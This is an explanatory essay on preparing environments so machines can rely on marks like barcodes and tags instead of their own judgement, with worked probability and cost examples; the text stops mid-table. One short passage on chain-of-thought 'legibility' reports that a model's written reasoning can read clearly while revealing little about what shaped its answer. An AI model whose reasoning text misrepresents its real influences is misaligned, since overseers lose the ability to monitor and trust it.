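# Making the World Readable to Machines Instead of Relying on Their Judgement

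## What it means to change the world instead of the machine

Engineers who want a machine to act correctly in an untidy world can improve the machine, so that it works out for itself what is in front of it, or change its surroundings, so that it has less to work out. Road authorities, camera makers and website owners already do a lot of the second to help software. This approach has its own difficulties, mostly fraud and the parts of the world that nobody has prepared. A supermarket checkout shows both approaches applied to one small task, identifying what a customer has just put on the counter.

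### A till that looks and a till that scans

A till can recognise a product by its appearance, as a shopper does. *Bridging the Catalog-to-Real Gap* (Zhang, Mazumder and Lomakin, 2026) describes such a system, built at Walmart to match photographs of goods on shelves with pictures in the company's catalogue. A neural network turns each picture into a long list of numbers. Training moves the lists for pictures of the same product closer together and the lists for different products further apart. Given a new photograph, the system returns the product whose catalogue picture has the nearest list.

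On 5,043 photographs, with 2,155 products to choose from, the best version ranked the right product first 80.73% of the time and in its top five 94.70% of the time. Gemini-Embedding-2, a general-purpose commercial model without the Walmart training, ranked the right product first 68.71% of the time. The system also works on products it was not trained on, as accuracy fell only to 80.23% when the team removed every test product from the training data. The photographs are crops from wide shots of whole shelves, and many are blurred or partly blocked, so the system would probably do better with a camera above a till.

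Shops make it hard for a machine to recognise products. Large stores stock millions of them, add new ones daily and keep changing the packaging, and many items differ from their neighbours only in size, flavour or a line of small print. *PRISM* (2025), which covers a system for recognising goods in shopping carts, gives the example of canned tomato paste and canned fire-roasted tomatoes, which nobody designed for a camera to tell apart.

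The other till identifies products by barcode, not by appearance. On 26 June 1974 a pack of Wrigley's gum in an Ohio supermarket became the first product to be scanned this way at a checkout, according to GS1, the organisation that administers the codes today. A scanner measures the widths of the dark and light bars and converts them into digits, and the till looks the digits up in the shop's price file. In the twelve-digit codes common in North America, the last digit is chosen so that three times the sum of the digits in odd positions, plus the sum of the digits in even positions, is a multiple of ten. For 036000291452 that gives 42 plus 18, which is 60. If the scanner gets any single digit wrong, the total is no longer a multiple of ten and the till can reject the reading. The Walmart matching rule has no such built-in check, because there is always a nearest picture, even for a product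 missing from the catalogue.

Barcodes also have problems. GS1 UK's *The iconic barcode turns 50 today* recalls that sunlight through shop windows sometimes stopped early scanners from working. The University of Tartu student project *Self Service Checkout With Object Detection* started from the untested assumption that customers dislike turning products over to find a small code. A bread roll has nowhere to print a barcode, which is why EuroShop's *AI product recognition in retail* (2026) suggests bakeries as a natural place for camera-based checkouts. Still, more than a billion products now carry GS1 barcodes. Barcodes have even helped train camera-based checkouts. The Walmart team gathered part of its training photographs with an app that scanned each product's barcode as it took the picture, which gave the network the correct label to learn from.

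The barcode is a *mark*: anything added to an object, place, person or file so that a machine can tell its status without working it out. The pack of gum, which carries the mark, is the *bearer*. The till, or the shop that operates it, is the *reader*, which looks for the mark and acts on it. The *issuer* is whoever makes a mark or authorises its use. Barcodes have several issuers, since GS1 administers the numbering and manufacturers print the barcodes. Since 2019, GS1 has also run a registry that retailers can use to verify the identity of the products they sell.

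Something is *machine-legible* when people have arranged it so that a machine can read what it needs with simple, reliable sensing. *Machine judgement* is a machine's conclusion about status or context, drawn from evidence that nobody prepared for it. It matters a great deal which of the two a machine relies on when it acts, though the border between them is not sharp. Walmart's catalogue pictures are a kind of preparation, and a scanner still has to find the bars on a crumpled bag of crisps.

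### Where the work goes

Organisms were adding things to the world to save themselves or others some thinking long before barcodes existed. *Epistemic Structure* (Chandrasekharan, 2005), a doctoral thesis in cognitive science, groups barcodes with the scent trails of ants and the page numbers in books as examples. Chandrasekharan uses the problem of getting disabled people into buildings to compare changing the machine with changing the world. An engineer could design a vehicle that climbs, jumps and flies, and so copes with any building. The engineer could instead study the buildings first and design a vehicle for low kerbs and straight stairs. The owners could add ramps, so that a simple wheelchair is enough. Or the building itself could detect each visitor and slide out a ramp. Chandrasekharan considers the ordinary ramp the most elegant of these solutions, and the most widely used.

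The checkout fits this scheme fairly well. Gemini-Embedding-2 is something like the vehicle designed for every building, the Walmart network is the vehicle fitted to the kerbs it will meet, and the barcode is the ramp. The twelve-point gap between the two networks shows how much a machine can gain from being adapted to its surroundings without changing them.

On Chandrasekharan's account, a ramp or a barcode saves so much effort because it exists for the task in hand. He imagines soccer fans walking to a match in a strange city. Street names and landmarks serve every errand equally, so the fans have to check them against a map and keep working out where they are. If the organisers put giant soccer balls on the corners along the route, the fans can just follow the balls. He calls the street names task-neutral structure and the balls task-specific structure. Similarly, a can's colours are there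 to sell tomatoes, so a machine has to infer the product number from them.

He also tested the idea in a simulated robot soccer league. Players on one team worked out for themselves which teammate to pass to. On another team, players yelled to help the one with the ball choose. Yelling raised passing accuracy by 8 to 17 percentage points and was less affected when he added noise or slowed the calculations. This was a simulation in which cooperative teammates had no reason to yell anything false, so the result is weak evidence about marks among strangers.

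Changing the world can also recreate the problem it was meant to solve. Chandrasekharan gives the example of browser bookmarks, which save the user a search until there are so many that the user has to search through them. Ramps also shift the cost from the manufacturer of a clever vehicle to the owner of every building, and a simple wheelchair can't enter a building whose owner hasn't paid for one.

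### Marks, surroundings and published data

People prepare the world for machines in three main ways. One is to add marks to objects without otherwise changing them. For example, an airline loops a barcoded tag round a suitcase's handle so that scanners along the conveyor can send the suitcase to the right flight.

People can also simplify a machine's surroundings. With a painted bicycle lane, a self-driving car has to work out where cyclists are likely to be. Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), part of the California transport department's road-sign manual, notes that physically separating a bicycle lane from motor traffic can make it easier for a car's sensors to detect. Cyclists don't have to wear labels for this to work. An *envelope* is an environment arranged so that a limited machine can do its task well. Separate lanes, fences and standard shapes can all help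 to create one.

People can also publish data about the world in a form that machines can query. A bus company might post a photograph of its timetable or release a file with separate fields for the stop, route and departure time. The bus stop looks the same either way, but the file lets a program look up the next departure without interpreting a picture.

Making a machine read web pages designed for people can be expensive. In *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) discuss web agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks online. A screenshot of a page leaves out whatever is inside a closed menu. The page's full code includes the menu, but it can run to more than a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. At that size, they estimated, a single task of twenty steps could cost about $40 with GPT-4.1, a model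 of the time. Prices have since fallen a lot, but the agent still has to read the clutter in the code. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) defines the alternative as an interface with structured inputs, explicit meanings and deterministic execution, so that the same request has the same effect each time.

The main reason to distinguish these methods is that they fail differently. A suitcase tag can tear off or end up on someone else's suitcase. A kerb is fixed in place, but it constrains everybody who uses the street, including people who have no interest in self-driving cars. Published data goes out of date when the world changes and nobody updates the file. Many real systems combine methods and so have more than one weakness. A barcode, for example, is a mark linked to published data, so if the price in the shop's file is wrong, it is wrong for every packet on the shelf,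 even when the bars are printed well.

### Other meanings of "legible"

In AI safety, "legibility" usually refers to machines that people can understand, rather than a world that machines can read. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, list legibility among ten principles for managing AI agents, meaning that people should be able to follow an agent's decisions. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines it more narrowly, as whether the user could follow a model's chain of thought, the text that the model writes on the way to an answer. Reasoning can score well on this measure even if it is confused or reveals nothing about the final output.

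A model's written reasoning can be easy to read without telling the reader what they need to know, just as a barcode can scan correctly without giving the till the information it needs. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports an attempt to tell from the text alone which steps of a model's reasoning had influenced its answer. This worked reasonably well for wrong answers and hardly at all for right ones.

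Political scientists call a society legible when officials can count, tax and administer it from a distance, the sense James C. Scott uses in Cato Unbound's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010). For example, people in the Connecticut towns of Durham and Guilford each name the road between them after the town at the other end, while the state calls it Route 77. These techniques resemble those used for machines, and are sometimes the same, but their purpose is government. A mark for machines can come from a private company, such as a gum manufacturer, and need not help anyone govern.

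### Who marks what for whom

Public agencies paint road lines and put up signs for both human drivers and self-driving cars. The Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the national standard in the United States, includes driving automation systems among the operators a sign or marking can be intended for.

In war, military medical services mark their hospitals, vehicles and staff with emblems such as the red cross and the red crescent so that enemy soldiers will spare them. A weapon that selects its own targets would also have to recognize these emblems.

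Camera makers, software companies and AI developers mark images, sound and text, either with a signed record of where a file came from or with a signal hidden in the content. The marks are meant for the platforms and detection tools that handle the file later and, through them, for the people who see or hear it.

Website owners mark their pages for software, for instance with a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a site that automated visitors should avoid. Lù and colleagues propose that owners go further and build a separate interface for agents.

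The barcode is an easier case than these because little depends on any one scan. Suppose a shopper peels the label off a pack of gum and sticks it on a bottle of whisky. The digits still add up to a multiple of ten, since that check tests only whether the code was read correctly, not whether it is on the right product, and the till charges for gum. The shop loses the price of a bottle, and an attentive cashier may well catch the swap. A car that follows an outdated lane line into a work zone, or a weapon that misses the emblem on an ambulance, can kill someone before anyone can notice the mistake. What has to be true of a mark before a machine may act on it without further checks?

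## Why a simpler environment can do the work of intelligence

A mark can replace a machine's judgement only if it does some of the work the judgement would have done. In the 1990s several researchers tried to describe that work exactly. They mostly studied animals, people and simulated cooks, but their explanations apply to anything that has to act with limited abilities.

### Counting the decisions

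*Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself* (Kirsh, 1996) begins with the biological point that a creature can improve its prospects by adapting to its surroundings, moving elsewhere or changing the surroundings. A body built for speed on flat ground is unlikely to be agile on rocks, so an animal that can make a path through the rocks gets more out of the body it has.

Kirsh, a cognitive scientist, compares such changes by representing a task as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a state of the world and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. The task has a starting state and one or more states that count as success. A full description also gives the resources each action uses, such as time or energy.

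Suppose a delivery robot enters a lobby with a parcel for the accounts office. Corridors A, B and C lead off the lobby, and each has three rooms. The robot can identify the office only by opening its door, so in the worst case it opens nine doors, and if every room is equally likely it opens five on average. Now someone puts up a sign in the lobby that directs visitors for accounts to corridor B. Reading the sign takes some effort, but the robot then opens at most three doors, or two on average.

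The reduction in search grows quickly with the length of the task. In *The Intelligent Use of Space* (1995), Kirsh calculates that if an agent can take b actions in each state and its goal is n steps away, it has about bⁿ routes to search. A cue that identifies the right action at every step reduces this to n choices. With three options at each of ten steps, the agent makes ten choices instead of searching 59,049 routes. Kirsh doubts that such figures mean much in practice, because few agents work through a whole plan before taking the first step.

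The sign may also be wrong. If the robot searches the corridor on the sign first and then tries the others, a wrong sign makes it open 6.5 doors on average, compared with five if there were no sign. The sign therefore reduces the average as long as it is right more than one time in three, which is how often a random guess would be right. The threshold is this low only because opening the wrong door does no harm and the robot can still search for itself; if it could only follow signs, a wrong sign would prevent it from delivering the parcel.

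### Fewer options, or the same options made clearer

The sign in the lobby doesn't change the graph, since the robot can still enter any corridor. Locking corridors A and C would remove arrows from the graph. Kirsh treats these as different kinds of redesign, and thinks that animals mostly use the kind that changes the graph. New Caledonian crows bite hooks out of twigs to get insects they couldn't reach before. A beaver that finds a stream too hard to dam looks for an easier one, and so never faces the hardest cases.

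Finding things out in advance also counts as simplifying the environment, because it changes the expected result of each action. On his way home at rush hour, Kirsh could take a short detour to a spot overlooking a motorway junction and then choose the faster of two routes. The detour took a few minutes but saved time on average. Published traffic data gives a driver, or a car, the same information without the detour.

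People also arrange things to make the right option easier to find, without changing the options themselves. Kirsh calls this improving the *cognitive congeniality* of the surroundings. One of his examples is a game in which two players take turns picking up cards numbered 1 to 9, and the first to collect three that add up to 15 wins. It is much harder than tic-tac-toe. But if the players lay the cards out in a square, with 2, 7, 6 in the top row, 9, 5, 1 in the middle and 4, 3, 8 at the bottom, every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. The players have the same moves as before, but the game is now tic-tac-toe. A computer would gain little from the square, because it can already do the sums easily. How much an arrangement helps depends on who or what is reading it, which is why a barcode works for a scanner but is useless to most shoppers.

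Kirsh reports that people who had to count 30 mixed coins without touching or pointing got the answer wrong more than half the time. The error rate was about 35% when they could point and about 20% when they could move the coins. Kirsh also reports a pilot study in which people looking for the longest of twenty sticks took over 55% longer and made more than three times as many errors when they couldn't handle the sticks. These results show that arrangement can matter a great deal to people with limited memory and attention, but we can't infer from them how much a given mark would help a machine.

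A change that helps with one task may harm another. Leaving a good stone where the nuts are saves an ape from having to find one next time, but the stone could attract predators. Kirsh therefore judges a redesign by its combined effect on all of a creature's tasks. This test works well enough for one ape, but when a city changes its streets to suit driverless cars, some people gain and others lose, and the combined effect doesn't settle whether the change is fair.

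### Keeping things where they belong

Signs and tidy cupboards are useful only while somebody maintains them. Research on planning had tended to assume that agents exploit regularities they find in the world. Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, pointed out that an agent that stays in the same world for a long time can also create and maintain them. Hammond, Converse and Grass (1995), in *The stabilization of environments*, took up the same subject, and Kirsh draws on their work in a household example. Someone who can count on finding clean glasses in the cupboard can set the table without searching the kitchen. But objects tend to scatter, so somebody has to keep putting the glasses back.

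Kirsh gives two reasons for doing this maintenance in advance. The first is that effort is easy to spare in a quiet moment and may be very hard to spare later. The second has more to do with safety. Even an expert has met only some of the situations that can arise, and may mistake a new one for a familiar one and respond badly. Maintenance makes unfamiliar situations rarer, so the expert's existing skills cover more of what happens.

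Agre and Horswill (1997) showed in *Lifeworld Analysis* how such habits can simplify a machine. Their program, Toast, is a short-order cook in a simulated kitchen. In one run it made an omelette, two pancakes and a slice of buttered toast, set the table and washed up, and it started the toast while the butter for the omelette was melting. Toast has no stored plan and no memory of what it has done. At each step it picks some food already under way and finds the next action in a lookup table. If the action needs a tool and the tool is dirty, Toast cleans it first. The lookup table can be very simple because the cook always breaks a fresh egg, beats a broken one and heats a beaten one.

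Toast has to distinguish the eggs it is supposed to be cooking from the spares. The first version followed the convention that any egg out of its shell belonged to an order. A later version used location as the mark. Eggs on the counter or in the pan belonged to an order, and spare eggs stayed in the refrigerator, so the cook only had to look at the work surface. A program that instead named and tracked every egg would need more memory for each new order and a reliable way of noticing when an egg had moved or changed.

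Because the kitchen is so orderly, Agre and Horswill could prove that cooks of this kind finish their orders. For example, a cook with an egg on each of two counters will finish both by working on whichever is in front of it and turning round from time to time. The proofs assume that food changes in only one direction and that the cook can always clean a tool without disturbing anything else. They also assume that everyone follows the convention. If a visitor left a spare egg on the counter, the later version of Toast would cook it. Agre and Horswill acknowledge that real people don't always use things in the customary way, and may well open a lid with the handle of a spoon.

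### Floridi's enveloping argument

Toast's kitchen existed only in software. In *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2011) argues that people have been rearranging the real world for machines in a similar way. He calls this *enveloping*, from "envelope", the robotics term for the space a robot can reach. A dishwasher, for instance, has its own envelope, a closed box in which spraying hot water is enough to clean a plate.

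His argument starts with the claim that machines lack intelligence. He says AI has been very successful at reproducing the results of intelligent behaviour but a dismal failure at producing intelligence itself. He wrote just after IBM's Watson beat human opponents at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and he took the win only as evidence that a machine can be smart without being intelligent.

The next premise is that unintelligent machines can do so much because their surroundings suit them. Floridi argues that drones and driverless vehicles were getting around more easily because the places they moved through had become more suitable for them. If so, anyone who wants more out of such machines has a reason to adapt more of the world to them, and Floridi thinks people have been doing this for decades without fully realising it. He ends by warning that technologies might "constrain us to adjust to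 them", because that may be the best, or even the only, way to make things work.

The dishwasher shows that an envelope can make up for a lack of skill, but not that envelopes explain most of the progress in AI. In his short editorial, Floridi doesn't estimate how much of the progress in drones came from their surroundings and how much from better software. He thinks people can manage the risk he warns about. Designers who notice what is happening could avoid the worst distortions, or put up with them until a better design is available.

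Floridi later restated the argument by contrasting chess with football, in a passage from his 2023 book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that is quoted in a Syndicate symposium on the book. The rules of chess generate every possible move, so a program can play itself and produce all the data it needs. The rules of football only limit what players may do with a ball they could kick even without the rules. Floridi expects AI to do best where people can make an activity more like chess.

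### Robbins's test for opaque machines

Floridi uses envelopes to explain when machines succeed, while Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, uses them to decide when people should accept a machine whose reasoning nobody can follow. Many critics want such systems to explain their decisions. Robbins replies that some of these systems are useful because they don't work the way people do, and that it is often better to confine them to places where they can do their job without causing harm.

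He says people must know five things about a system to build such an envelope: its training data, inputs, function, outputs and boundaries, meaning the range of situations in which it will operate. His example is a program that classifies pictures of moles. The input is a picture, the function is to detect cancer, and the output is either "malignant" or "not malignant". The training data matters because developers had trained such programs mostly on fair-skinned patients, and the programs did worse on darker skin. A doctor who knows all this can decide when to use the program without knowing how it classifies a mole.

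An envelope doesn't have to restrict a machine's inputs if it limits the outputs to harmless ones. Robbins imagines a phone app that draws on weather data, the user's voice, pictures of the user's face and anything else it can find, but can only advise the user whether to wear a jacket. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, could take in footage from security cameras all over the world and still produce only legal Go moves. Robbins is much more worried about driverless cars, which meet endless combinations of weather, traffic and pedestrians and have outputs that can kill. Because a road with no surprises would be so hard to build, he concludes that putting such cars on ordinary roads is unethical.

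Robbins's examples can make confinement look easier than it is. One is a program that listens to emergency calls and alerts the operator to signs of cardiac arrest. He argues that if it misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it. That is true only if operators stay as alert as before. If they learn to wait for the alert and the program misses a case, a caller could die whom an unaided operator would have saved. The envelope has to include the people who work with the machine, so a list of the program's inputs and outputs is not enough to define it.

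### When the machine can judge for itself

Robbins set aside general AI, which would accept unlimited kinds of input and perform many different tasks, as "not even on the horizon". As of late 2026, general-purpose models that fit this description are in daily use. They interpret photographs, documents and web pages that people made for other people, and write working software from loose instructions. Even the general-purpose model in the Walmart test usually picked the right product. Robbins's five questions still make sense for a particular use of such a model, where an operator can limit what it can do, but they have no short answers when applied to the model as a whole.

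In his replies in the Syndicate symposium, held after the release of ChatGPT, Floridi still maintains his first premise, that AI is a new form of agency and not intelligence. He may be right, but the rest of his argument doesn't depend on it. Machines needed envelopes because they performed badly outside them. A robot that could cook in any ordinary kitchen wouldn't need a special one, whether or not it understood cooking.

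The premise that machines can't cope with unprepared evidence is now false for many tasks. One could reply on his behalf that today's models do have an envelope, made up of all the text and pictures that people have put into digital form. This is partly right, because a model can't read a ledger that nobody has scanned. But people wrote most of that text for other people, and scanning a page takes far less preparation than labelling everything on it.

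Better machine judgement removes the main reason for machine-readable marks that only repeat what a competent observer could see. Kirsh remarks that a dry vegetable beside the sink in effect carries a "wash me" label for any cook who comes in. A capable model can read that arrangement too, so nobody has to tag the vegetable. Machines can then use conventions that people already keep for their own benefit, which relieves some of the pressure to adapt that worries Floridi.

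Cost is a weaker reason to label things than it was, because machine judgement has become cheaper. A label costs money once to make, plus any maintenance, while judgement costs money every time. If a label costs one cent and judging costs a cent more than reading the label, the label pays for itself on its first use. If the difference falls to a hundredth of a cent, it takes a hundred uses. A barcode is still easily worth the money, since it costs almost nothing to add to a wrapper that the manufacturer prints anyway, but tagging every chair in an office might not be.

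Speed still matters in some settings, though a robot putting away the shopping doesn't need to be fast. In *Enveloping the World*, the abstract of a 2013 talk, Floridi mentions financial markets among the settings where programs can decide and act within fractions of a second because all the relevant data is machine-readable. Models will get faster, but looking up a price will probably remain quicker than working one out from a document.

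A stronger reason to simplify the environment is that it can let designers prove a machine will work. Agre and Horswill could prove that their cook would finish because they knew every state that an egg or a pan could be in. Testing a general model on photographs gives a useful measure of its success rate on those photographs, but doesn't rule out a bad failure on the next one. More capable models will fail less often, but they can also do more things, which makes it harder to list everything that might go wrong. A restriction on their outputs still applies however they reason.

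Marks can also help establish who was responsible for a mistake, but only if someone can tell who issued them. If a machine acted on a mark and kept a record of it, investigators can see what it read and may be able to trace the issuer. If it acted on its own judgement, they have to reconstruct its reasons, and even a model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to what influenced its answer. Robbins thinks a person refused a loan deserves an explanation, and he would bar opaque systems from making such decisions.

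Progress in AI makes the least difference where the important facts can't be seen. In Agre and Horswill's example, hospital staff can't see whether an instrument is sterile, so they sterilise critical instruments after use and disinfect surfaces whether or not they seem to need it. They assume that a tongue depressor is clean if it is wrapped in paper and dirty if it is in the bin. Greater intelligence wouldn't help them judge an unwrapped one left on a table. Ownership and permission can't be seen either, and two identical record players can belong to different people. A capable model can guess that a record player belongs to the person whose house it is in, but it will be wrong if the owner has lent it to a friend. The paper wrapper is better evidence than such a guess, provided that whoever sealed it sterilised the contents first.

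## When a mark can replace judgement and when it can only add to it

Hospital staff can rely on the wrapper round a tongue depressor only if several things went right before they picked it up, and the same is true of a machine that relies on a mark. Suppose a university sends a robot to clear out a crowded basement. The university issues green tags for valuables, meaning anything somebody would miss, and the robot scraps everything without one. When the tags are the robot's only way to tell valuables from junk, six conditions must hold for it to rely on them, and each can fail on its own.

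1. The tag tracks the property that matters. If the university issues tags by purchase price, a dead freezer gets one and a notebook of unrepeatable results doesn't.
2. The robot can read the tag. A tag that faces the wall protects nothing.
3. The tag is genuine. Someone who wants to keep a broken chair can print a green tag at home.
4. The binding holds, so the tag stays on its rightful bearer. If the tag on a microscope falls onto a box of old packaging, the robot keeps the packaging and scraps the microscope.
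5. The tag is up to date. A centrifuge may keep its tag for years after its owner has bought a new one.
6. Coverage is high. A researcher on leave may never hear about the scheme, so none of her samples has a tag.

A mark can track the wrong property even when nobody cheats. In the 2000s a certification company called TRUSTe issued a seal that websites could display. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman checked the holders against safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board he sat on. His earlier article, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, reports that among more than 500,000 popular sites, SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified ones as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. A visitor who took the seal as a sign of general safety would therefore have done better to ignore it. Edelman blames lax checks, which let less trustworthy sites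 seek and get the seal. TRUSTe (2006) disputed this, pointing out that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to make changes first. But its standards concerned privacy and consent, and a site could perhaps meet them and still be unsafe in other ways.

### How much to infer from a mark

Each of the six kinds of failure changes coverage, the false-mark rate, or both. Coverage, c, is the share of valuables that carry a tag the robot can detect. The false-mark rate, f, is the share of junk that carries a tag. Coverage falls when a tag faces the wall or a researcher is on leave, and the false-mark rate rises when tags are home-made or outdated. A tag that falls from a microscope onto some packaging lowers c and raises f.

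The robot also needs to know how common valuables are. Call their share of all the objects π. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that an object deserves protection, with and without a mark:

P(protected | mark) = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

P(protected | no mark) = π(1 − c) / (π(1 − c) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

In a set of 1,000 objects with π = 0.1, c = 0.9 and f = 0.01, 90 of the 100 valuables have tags, and so do 9 of the 900 pieces of junk. A tagged object is therefore valuable 90 times out of 99, a probability of 0.91. Of the 901 objects without tags, 10 are valuable, a probability of 0.011.

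Now suppose people discover how useful the tags are, and f rises to 0.2. Then 180 pieces of junk have tags, so only 90 of the 270 tagged objects are valuable, a probability of 0.33. The probability for an untagged object hardly changes, at 0.014. If f goes back to 0.01 and coverage drops to 0.5, a tagged object is still valuable 85% of the time, but the probability for an untagged one rises to 0.053, nearly five times its original value.

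A tag is also weaker evidence when a smaller share of the objects is valuable. With c and f at their original values but only one valuable object in a hundred, a tagged object has a 0.48 probability of being valuable, so it is slightly more likely to be junk. Coverage can also vary between departments. An average of 0.9 might mean that nine departments tag all their valuables and a tenth, of the same size, has never heard of the scheme. An untagged object from the tenth department is valuable with probability 0.10, not 0.011, and a robot that relies only on the average will scrap every valuable there.

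### When to act

These probabilities don't settle what the robot should do, since that also depends on how bad each mistake is. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose whatever has the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that an object is valuable, L the cost of scrapping a valuable and B the cost of holding back needlessly, in this case by keeping a piece of junk. Scrapping the object costs pL on average and leaving it costs (1 − p)B. Scrapping is better when pL is less than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

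p < B / (B + L)

If losing a valuable is 19 times as bad as keeping a piece of junk, the robot should scrap an object only when the probability that it is valuable is below 0.05. Before the university introduced tags, every object had a 0.1 chance of being valuable, so the robot should have scrapped nothing. With tags, the probability for an untagged object drops to 0.011, so the robot can scrap it. If coverage falls to 0.5, that probability rises to 0.053 and the robot should stop scrapping altogether.

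The worse the harm, the higher coverage has to be. If f is 0.01, coverage must exceed 91% for a harm 99 times as bad as a needless stop, and 99% for one 999 times as bad. The formula doesn't determine how bad a lost notebook is compared with a dead freezer, so someone still has to decide that.

False tags are less dangerous here than missing ones. Even with f at 0.2, a tagged object is valuable with probability 0.33, far above the threshold, so the robot should leave all the tagged objects alone, even though 180 of them are junk. It should ignore the tags only if L is less than twice B. The reverse is true of a mark that grants permission, such as a door pass, because a forged pass lets an intruder in, while a lost one only keeps an employee waiting.

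The robot might also be able to call a person. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, use the standard rule that a machine should decline to decide when its expected loss from deciding is greater than the loss from declining. Suppose the loss is 1 for keeping a piece of junk, 19 for scrapping a valuable and 0.5 for having a reliable person look. At the original values of c and f, calling someone is never worthwhile, because the expected loss is 0.21 for scrapping an untagged object and 0.09 for leaving a tagged one. Once f reaches 0.2, the expected loss from leaving a tagged object is 0.67, so a person should check every tagged object. If coverage drops to 0.5 instead, the untagged objects need checking, and in both cases people have to do work that the scheme was supposed to save them.

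### Why false marks multiply

So far f has been fixed, but people decide whether to get a tag, and they have a reason to get one once it benefits them. In the basement, a tag gets them free storage.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this kind of situation as a game. A player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. A player called Contestant, who knows the rule, can pay to change how he appears, and does so whenever the change costs less than acceptance is worth to him. In the paper's example, a school has noticed that children from homes with many books do well. The pattern may be real when the school finds it, but if the school starts admitting children on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads. People can weigh the cost of printing a false tag against its benefit in the same way, though printing one is illegal and buying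 books isn't.

Economists and biologists have long asked why anyone can trust signals. The economist Michael Spence gave one answer, restated in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019). A signal can separate people perfectly if signalling more strongly is less costly for those who deserve better treatment. In biology, the Handicap Principle held that a signal must be costly even for honest senders. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) showed mathematically that this is wrong, using models in which an honest signal can be stable even if it costs the sender nothing or benefits them. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) attributes honesty to the potential cost of cheating.

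A mark can be cheap for the people entitled to it, provided that false marks are expensive. Suppose a tag costs 10p to print and saves a hoarder £20 in storage. With no checks, every hoarder has a reason to print one. If the university inspects one tag in five and fines people £150 for a false one, a false tag costs £30.10 on average and isn't worth having. An honest user still pays 10p. But the inspector must be able to tell valuables from junk, so the scheme still needs somebody's judgement, even though the robot doesn't have to use any.

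Two studies of Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, show what can happen when a signal becomes easy for everyone to produce. The signals were written applications read by people rather than marks read by machines, but they too depended on being easier for some people to produce than for others. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before large language models came into wide use, an application tailored to the job was good evidence of effort and ability. A worker whose application was one standard deviation more tailored had the same advantage as one who bid $26 less. After the models came into wide use, tailoring no longer predicted whether the person hired would complete the job. In a simulation of the market without this signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

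Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened after the platform launched its own writing tool in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks from employers fell by 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which ones those were. Employers paid more attention to workers' reputation scores, which are harder to fake. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs over the months they studied, so the simulation may overstate the losses, or the losses may take longer to appear.

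Machine readers create rewards of this kind too. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found in experiments that an "Overall Pick" tag greatly increased the chance that an AI shopping agent chose a product, while a "Sponsored" tag reduced it. Sellers therefore have a reason to seek the first tag and get rid of the second.

A reader that expects gaming can set a stricter rule. Suppose the school wants children from homes with more than 200 books, and a place is worth the price of 100 books to any family. If the school asks for 300, only families that started with more than 200 will find it worth buying the rest. The school gets the children it wanted, but a family with 250 books has to buy 50 that it doesn't need. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) proves that this problem is general. Under broad assumptions about costs, if an institution makes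 its decisions more accurate by guarding against gaming, deserving people have to do more to qualify. The extra burden can fall hardest on already disadvantaged groups.

The reader can also give the signal less weight. Frankel and Kartik imagine a decision-maker who gives some data a weight of 1, sees people manipulate it, and keeps adjusting the weight until it matches how informative the data now is, at 0.7, say. They prove that a lower weight, perhaps 0.6, gives more accurate decisions, because people then have less reason to manipulate the data. The lower weight is hard to stick to, since the data will then seem informative enough to justify 0.75. Their model treats errors in both directions as equally bad, so it would be a poor guide for a robot that might scrap something valuable. The university could apply the idea more safely by having tags expire after three months. A false tag would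 then be less useful, and the robot would still respect every current one.

Alkarmi and colleagues show that declining to decide can discourage manipulation, because a cheat has to change more to get out of the doubtful range. This assumes that the cheat gains nothing from an undecided case. Declining to decide would backfire in the basement, because a robot that leaves doubtful objects where they are gives the hoarder what he wants. The doubtful objects would have to go to a person who can scrap them.

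None of these remedies is permanent, because the cost of cheating changes. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, point out that this cost depends on past decisions, a dependence most earlier work had ignored. For instance, if tags work well for a year, somebody may start selling convincing copies.

### Adding judgement to the mark

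Suppose the university now lets the robot judge objects by their appearance alone. The robot recognises 80 of the 100 valuables and mistakes 90 of the 900 pieces of junk for valuables. The tags still have c = 0.9 and f = 0.01. The university can rely on the tag alone, stop the scrapping when either the tag or the robot's judgement indicates that the object is valuable, or stop it only when both do.

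If the errors are independent, the robot scraps a valuable under the either-can-stop rule only when tag and judgement both miss it, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. It keeps a piece of junk unless both get it right, so the probability is 1 − 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.109. When both must agree, the robot recognises only 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of valuables, but keeps just 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the junk. With B = 1 and L = 19, the totals are:

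| Rule | Valuables scrapped (of 100) | Junk kept (of 900) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tag decides alone | 10 | 9 | 199 |
| Either one can stop the robot | 2 | 98 | 136 |
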